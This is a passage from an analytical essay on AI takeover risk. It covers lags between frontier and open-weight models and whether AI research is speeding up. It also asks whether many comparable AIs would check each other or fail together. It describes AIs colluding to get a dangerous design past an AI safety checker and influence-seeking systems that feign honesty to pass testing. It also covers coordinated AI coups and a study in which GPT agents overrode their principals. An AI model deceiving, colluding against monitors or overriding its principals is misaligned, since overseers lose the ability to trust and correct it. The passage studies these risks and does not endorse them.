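The best-measured lag is between closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that a publicly available closed model had reached the score of the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out a month before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has not widened steadily across flagship models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

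Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or eight points on the index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may understate how far behind the trailing models are.

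Hacking is one of the skills that Bostrom's AI would use to take over, and open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than Epoch AI's general average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

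The lag that matters most to Bostrom is between the leader and its nearest rival. None of these figures measures it, because that rival is usually another company with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 169 points on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. If eight points represent about four months of progress, Google was about six weeks behind. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by 11 November Anthropic had a model at 174, which is ten weeks of progress beyond the October leaders by the same rough conversion. These gaps are at the short end of the range that Bostrom found in the superpowers' races.

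The lead has also passed from one company to another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it led for a while. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. OpenAI's acceleration gave it only a temporary lead, much as Garfinkel would expect.

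This evidence favours Garfinkel's account of how very capable AI will develop. General systems did not arrive suddenly in a world of narrow ones, and several companies have comparable models, though the comparison covers only released models. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A project heading for a decisive lead would also have good reason not to release its best system.

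### Whether progress is accelerating

A short lag matters more when progress is fast, so evidence of acceleration counts against relying on these small gaps. The most attention has gone to OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

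This does not mean that the models were becoming capable seven times as fast. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also gives an ordinary explanation for the sudden change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the results of two years' research then arrived together. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February, but this had not produced a large public lead by October, when its best model was only level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index.

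The evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on AI research, and METR's evaluators had better access to it than most outsiders. They spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. That fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting reasoning models, a benefit OpenAI had got earlier. If so, AI's contribution to research explains less of the acceleration.

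In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI's speed-up of AI research will compound. Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. For an intelligence explosion, the loop must keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. After METR's findings, Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had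 believed and the third a bit stronger. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way".

Davidson's model describes how fast AI improves, but it does not settle who leads. If computing power is the main constraint, companies with similar amounts of it should stay fairly close, which would support Garfinkel's objection. But if several companies go through an intelligence explosion a few months apart, the time between them may stay constant while the leader's advantage in capability multiplies. For a three-month lag to become a hundredfold gap in the length of tasks AI can complete, that length would have to double about every two weeks. This is nearly eight times the pace of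 2024 and 2025, so the pace itself would have to double about three times. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, if it applied to task length, would account for the first of these three doublings. As of December 2026 there was no public evidence of the other two, but on Cotra's extrapolation they could follow within a year. That would leave little time for the trial and error that Garfinkel expects from gradual progress.

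## Whether many comparable AIs would protect people

If gradual progress leaves several AI systems with similar abilities, no single system has a decisive strategic advantage, and Garfinkel expects that people could use some of them to keep a dangerous one in check. Writers on AI call such a world *multipolar*, and *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that multipolar worlds tend to be safer than worlds with one dominant power. People could still lose control in a multipolar world. The AIs might take over together, or compete so hard that people gradually lose influence over the economy and government. The AIs, or the states and companies that own them, might also go to war.

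### How many independent systems there would be

There are fewer independent checks than deployed systems, because a company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" will decide almost everything. Copies share whatever flaws training left in the original. Models from different companies may also share flaws if their makers use similar methods and data. A *correlated failure* happens when many AI systems go wrong together because of a shared cause, such as a common flaw.

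An invented example shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each of five systems has a 30 percent chance of having bad goals. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five have bad goals is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If they are fully correlated, it is 30 percent. The middle column below assumes a 10 percent chance that a shared cause determines the outcome for all five together, and independence otherwise.

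| Systems with bad goals | Independent | One-in-ten chance of a shared cause | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 78% | 30% |
| At least three | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| All five | 0.24% | 3.2% | 30% |

If the systems are independent, at least one will probably go wrong, but people will almost always have at least one they can trust. A small chance of a shared cause makes total failure 13 times as likely, and adding more systems then hardly helps. With ten systems, the probability that all are bad falls to 0.0006 percent if they are independent, but only to 3 percent if there is a small chance of a shared cause. Dung and Mai similarly argue that combining safety techniques gives a strong defence only if the techniques do not tend to fail together.

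A correlated failure can also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents with the same weakness may all be confident in the same wrong answer, so their agreement looks like confirmation. This is a problem for Garfinkel's example of asking GPT-7 how to stop GPT-8, since one company would probably have trained both in much the same way. But correlation can also help people. The chance that no system has bad goals is 70 percent in the fully correlated case, compared with 17 percent if the systems are independent.

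Bad goals alone do not make AI systems cooperate. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples are both dangerous, but each would rather have all the metal for itself. Even copies of one model might compete if each wanted resources for itself, though they would have little reason to if they all wanted the same outcome for the world.

### Whether AIs would take control together

*AI coordination* means AI systems acting together for ends that the people who deploy them do not share. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as a separate route to takeover. He distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group of AIs that are able to coordinate and could take over if they did. He thinks people should try never to create an AI that could take over alone, and that they may well succeed. A group that could take over together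 is harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain each other. They might need a superintelligent AI to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker, or to supervise an AI assistant whose work people cannot follow. If only agents B, C and D can stop agent A, then all four together may be able to overpower everyone else.

Carlsmith adds that this does not strictly follow. People might monitor every channel the four agents could use to communicate. They could also get some of their protection from AI that does not pursue goals, ordinary tools they can verify, or technology that favours defenders. He still thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over if development continues unabated. Whether they do depends on their goals. Every AI whose help the plan requires has to join in, and a single loyal member could expose the plot, obstacles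 that an AI acting alone would not face.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity. He imagines an AI that secretly wants staples designing a machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking the design for safety. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved the design. If the checker could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would have a motive to approve a dangerous machine. People could not take part in such a deal because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

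In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to a world in which AIs have laws and property. They argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without his neighbours thinking him a thief. AIs that found it hard to trust each other might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Yudkowsky and Soares also count any set of AI instances working toward the same end as one AI. Under that definition, a world with millions of deployed systems could contain only one AI, and Garfinkel's appeal to many systems would fail unless those systems had different aims.

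These deals may be difficult even for very capable AIs. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers an ideal case in which AIs read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared goal. It doubts that this will happen in quite this way, because an AI's values will probably not be written as an explicit formula, and one AI might deceive another about what code it is running. Present models are huge arrays of numbers from which nobody can reliably read off a goal. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for AIs far beyond human ability. Before AIs reach that level, there could be a period when they are capable enough to be useful guards but cannot make secure bargains with each other. Gradual progress would make that period longer.

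The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed using AIs to guard against other AIs. After his Stanford talk, *Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), a listener asked about malicious changes to an AI's goals. According to a transcript in the discussion of Grace's notes on Bostrom's book, Omohundro favoured a large community of AIs and people living under a kind of constitution. He said people would be too slow to monitor the AIs, "but AIs could monitor AIs", and every member would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules.

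Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AIs could enforce a constitution that left people out. Omohundro's proposal works only if the AIs care about people's rights, or if people keep enough power to insist on those rights. He argued in the same talk that developers have to build in human values from the beginning, including respect for human rights and property. His proposal was therefore a way to contain a few bad AIs in a mostly good population, and it would not help much if most of the AIs were bad.

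Drexler relies less on the AIs' values. In a section of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he claims that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Collusion tends to be harder when the participants differ more in ability, knowledge, situation and role, and when their roles are adversarial, as with auditors and competitors. A system trying to collude would have to find partners that understood the offer and did not report it.

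Drexler mostly has in mind systems with no goals that a bribe could serve, whereas Yudkowsky mostly has in mind agents that would each gain from half a universe. Both could be right about the systems they describe, so the outcome depends on which kind people build. Meeting Drexler's conditions also takes deliberate effort. Five copies of the best available model, given the same information, meet almost none of them, but using those copies may be the cheapest way to get five opinions.

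### Competition that leaves people behind

Bostrom devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* to worlds in which no single power takes control. He compares human workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as machines replaced them. If AIs could do all work more cheaply, wages might fall below what people need to live on. People who owned capital could still become very rich, because the economy would grow enormously. But AIs can copy themselves quickly, so their population might grow until each earned only enough to cover its running costs. Competition might then favour minds that have no leisure and perhaps no consciousness, which could leave a very wealthy society with nobody to benefit from the wealth.

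Bostrom also doubts that such a world would stay multipolar. Copies of one mind could form large groups with shared aims and so avoid the internal rivalries that limit human organisations. One group might outgrow the rest, or several might unite by treaty, so a slow takeoff could still end in a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says a fairly stable balance among many AIs is possible, but notes that their population might grow rapidly as they copied themselves.

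In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how people could lose influence while their lives were apparently improving. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn how to help him decide whether he should in the same way. AI would make people much better at the first kind of task than at the second. Police could lower the number of reported crimes by hiding information and suppressing complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct these measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them and they would have to delegate that work to AI as well. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there might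 never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Garfinkel objected that people have relied increasingly on crude measures since the Industrial Revolution and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. Carlier and Davidson (2020) report this objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* The history is good evidence against expecting disaster whenever an institution pursues a crude target. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's later stage, because people could still understand and replace the measures throughout that period.

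The AI researcher Andrew Critch blames competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that automates most of a manager's work. Companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, in materials, construction and robotics, until together they can operate without outside help. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Their products are so cheap that nobody can show in court that they harm consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

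Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks automating instead of being left behind, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if someone distracts one member. Making one company's AI safe would not necessarily change where the whole economy was heading, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

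The story depends on misalignment as well as competition, though. In Critch's account, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and could spend its profits as they wished, and the shareholders need breathable air. Companies that served their owners perfectly could still pollute too much, because each would gain from its own production while everyone shared the damage. But the owners would have the same reasons as people today to agree on limits, and they would have AIs willing to help enforce them.

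### Sudden breakdown and war

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well. Testing may miss such systems because, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, seeming honest is the best way to gain influence. At first these systems would do useful work. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually, society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.

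Christiano thinks the final failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would stop behaving as intended, the disruption would push others into unfamiliar conditions, and more would fail. The AIs need not have planned anything together. Carlsmith explains that one shock could affect many of them because a weakened society gives every power-seeking AI a better chance at the same time, and once one has openly rebelled, others may join in the hope of sharing the winnings. He thinks people could prevent this more easily if the attempts were months apart, since they could regain control after each one. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called a version of this scenario the most plausible disaster he could think of. In the discussion, he described it as a coup in which powerful AIs decide it is time to form a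 new coalition and overturn the old order.

This scenario challenges Garfinkel's confidence in early warnings. Christiano expects people to see some failures and broadly understand the danger, but he thinks they may not adopt an expensive remedy until a clear warning arrives. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Each repair might also teach the remaining systems how to avoid being caught, or select for systems that already know how. Garfinkel's reply about failed lies still has some force, since a large population of influence-seeking AIs would probably include some that revealed themselves too early. People would then have to find out what the exposed systems had in common with the others and change how they trained AIs.

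Having more than one AI power can add to the danger of a deadly war, even if every AI has the goals its owners intended. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and to retaliate automatically with overwhelming force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people decide to retaliate based on information from the malfunctioning system. Better detection would make such an accident less likely, but the countries would still have a policy of answering major threats with major threats. A slower war would give people more time to negotiate, though Critch notes that it could also be fatal if both sides kept building autonomous weapons.

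### Whether smarter agents serve people worse

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) doubts that Christiano's scenarios fit what economists know about delegation. When one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal does not, the agent can keep some extra benefit, which economists call an agency rent. Hanson argues that rents plausibly grow in proportion to the work done. If AI doubles what people get done, they may lose twice as much to their agents, but they are still better off. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with smarter ones.

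Hanson's summary of the research is compatible with the worry about AI coordination, because he lists agents' ability to coordinate among the things that make them harder to manage. Copies of one model might be unusually good at coordinating. Others questioned whether the research applies to AI at all. Stuart Armstrong discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). According to Carlier and Davidson's summary, he argued that economists assume someone can enforce the contract, which may not be true of advanced AI. A commenter on Armstrong's post expected smarter advisers to produce both greater successes and more damaging failures.

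Carlier and Davidson searched the economics literature and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the nasty surprise in Bostrom's scenario. The research therefore cannot show that such surprises are unlikely. Carlier and Davidson partly agreed with Hanson about contracts, arguing that people would soon stop using AIs if they could not enforce agreements with them. This is reassuring only if people notice the problem while they can still do without the AIs.

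Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. AIs could earn ordinary rents and save them until they had more influence over the future than people did. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless a conflict follows. People would lose when the AIs used their wealth, which models of agency rents do not cover. Carlier and Davidson point out that competition could keep the AIs' earnings small, because copying an AI is much easier than training a new human worker. A principal choosing among otherwise identical agents could pick the one whose interests conflicted least with the task. But the principal would have to know which one that was, and the agents would have to compete honestly.

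More recent work uses the economics to find remedies. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents secretly pursuing their own goals are a case of hidden information, and that economists already have ways to reduce the resulting losses. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training to an incomplete contract because designers cannot specify a reward for every situation. Neither point settles whether rents would rise as AIs became smarter.

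In an early test of delegation, Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin-Men*, gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which their principal's objectives conflicted with the models' own tendencies. Both models sometimes overrode the principal. GPT-3.5 adapted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its trained values. The results show that an AI can conflict with its user without any plan to gain power, but they show no simple trend with intelligence. They are very weak evidence about takeover, because the experiment did not test whether several agents would cooperate against their principals, and both models are far less capable than those of 2026.

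### Which replies count against Garfinkel

Correlated failure is the strongest challenge to Garfinkel's objection. The objection depends on people having at least some capable systems they can trust, and having many systems doesn't help if one training method has made them all untrustworthy. Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems weakens Garfinkel's other main support, the expectation that small failures will teach people what to fix. Both problems could arise without a sudden jump in capabilities or a single leading system.

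Yudkowsky's argument about bargaining would restore most of Bostrom's conclusion, with a coalition of AIs in place of the single AI. It is a serious reply if the AIs can verify each other's commitments. But Garfinkel had already said he would not count on misaligned AIs to balance each other out, so he can accept the argument and still hope that people will use the earlier, weaker systems to learn how to align the later ones.

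The economic and military scenarios are consistent with Garfinkel's objection to the single-AI takeover. Bostrom's crowded digital economy, the first part of Christiano's account and Critch's stories all describe ways people could lose power or die in the gradual, multipolar world that Garfinkel expects. They are reasons to worry about that world, as Garfinkel did.
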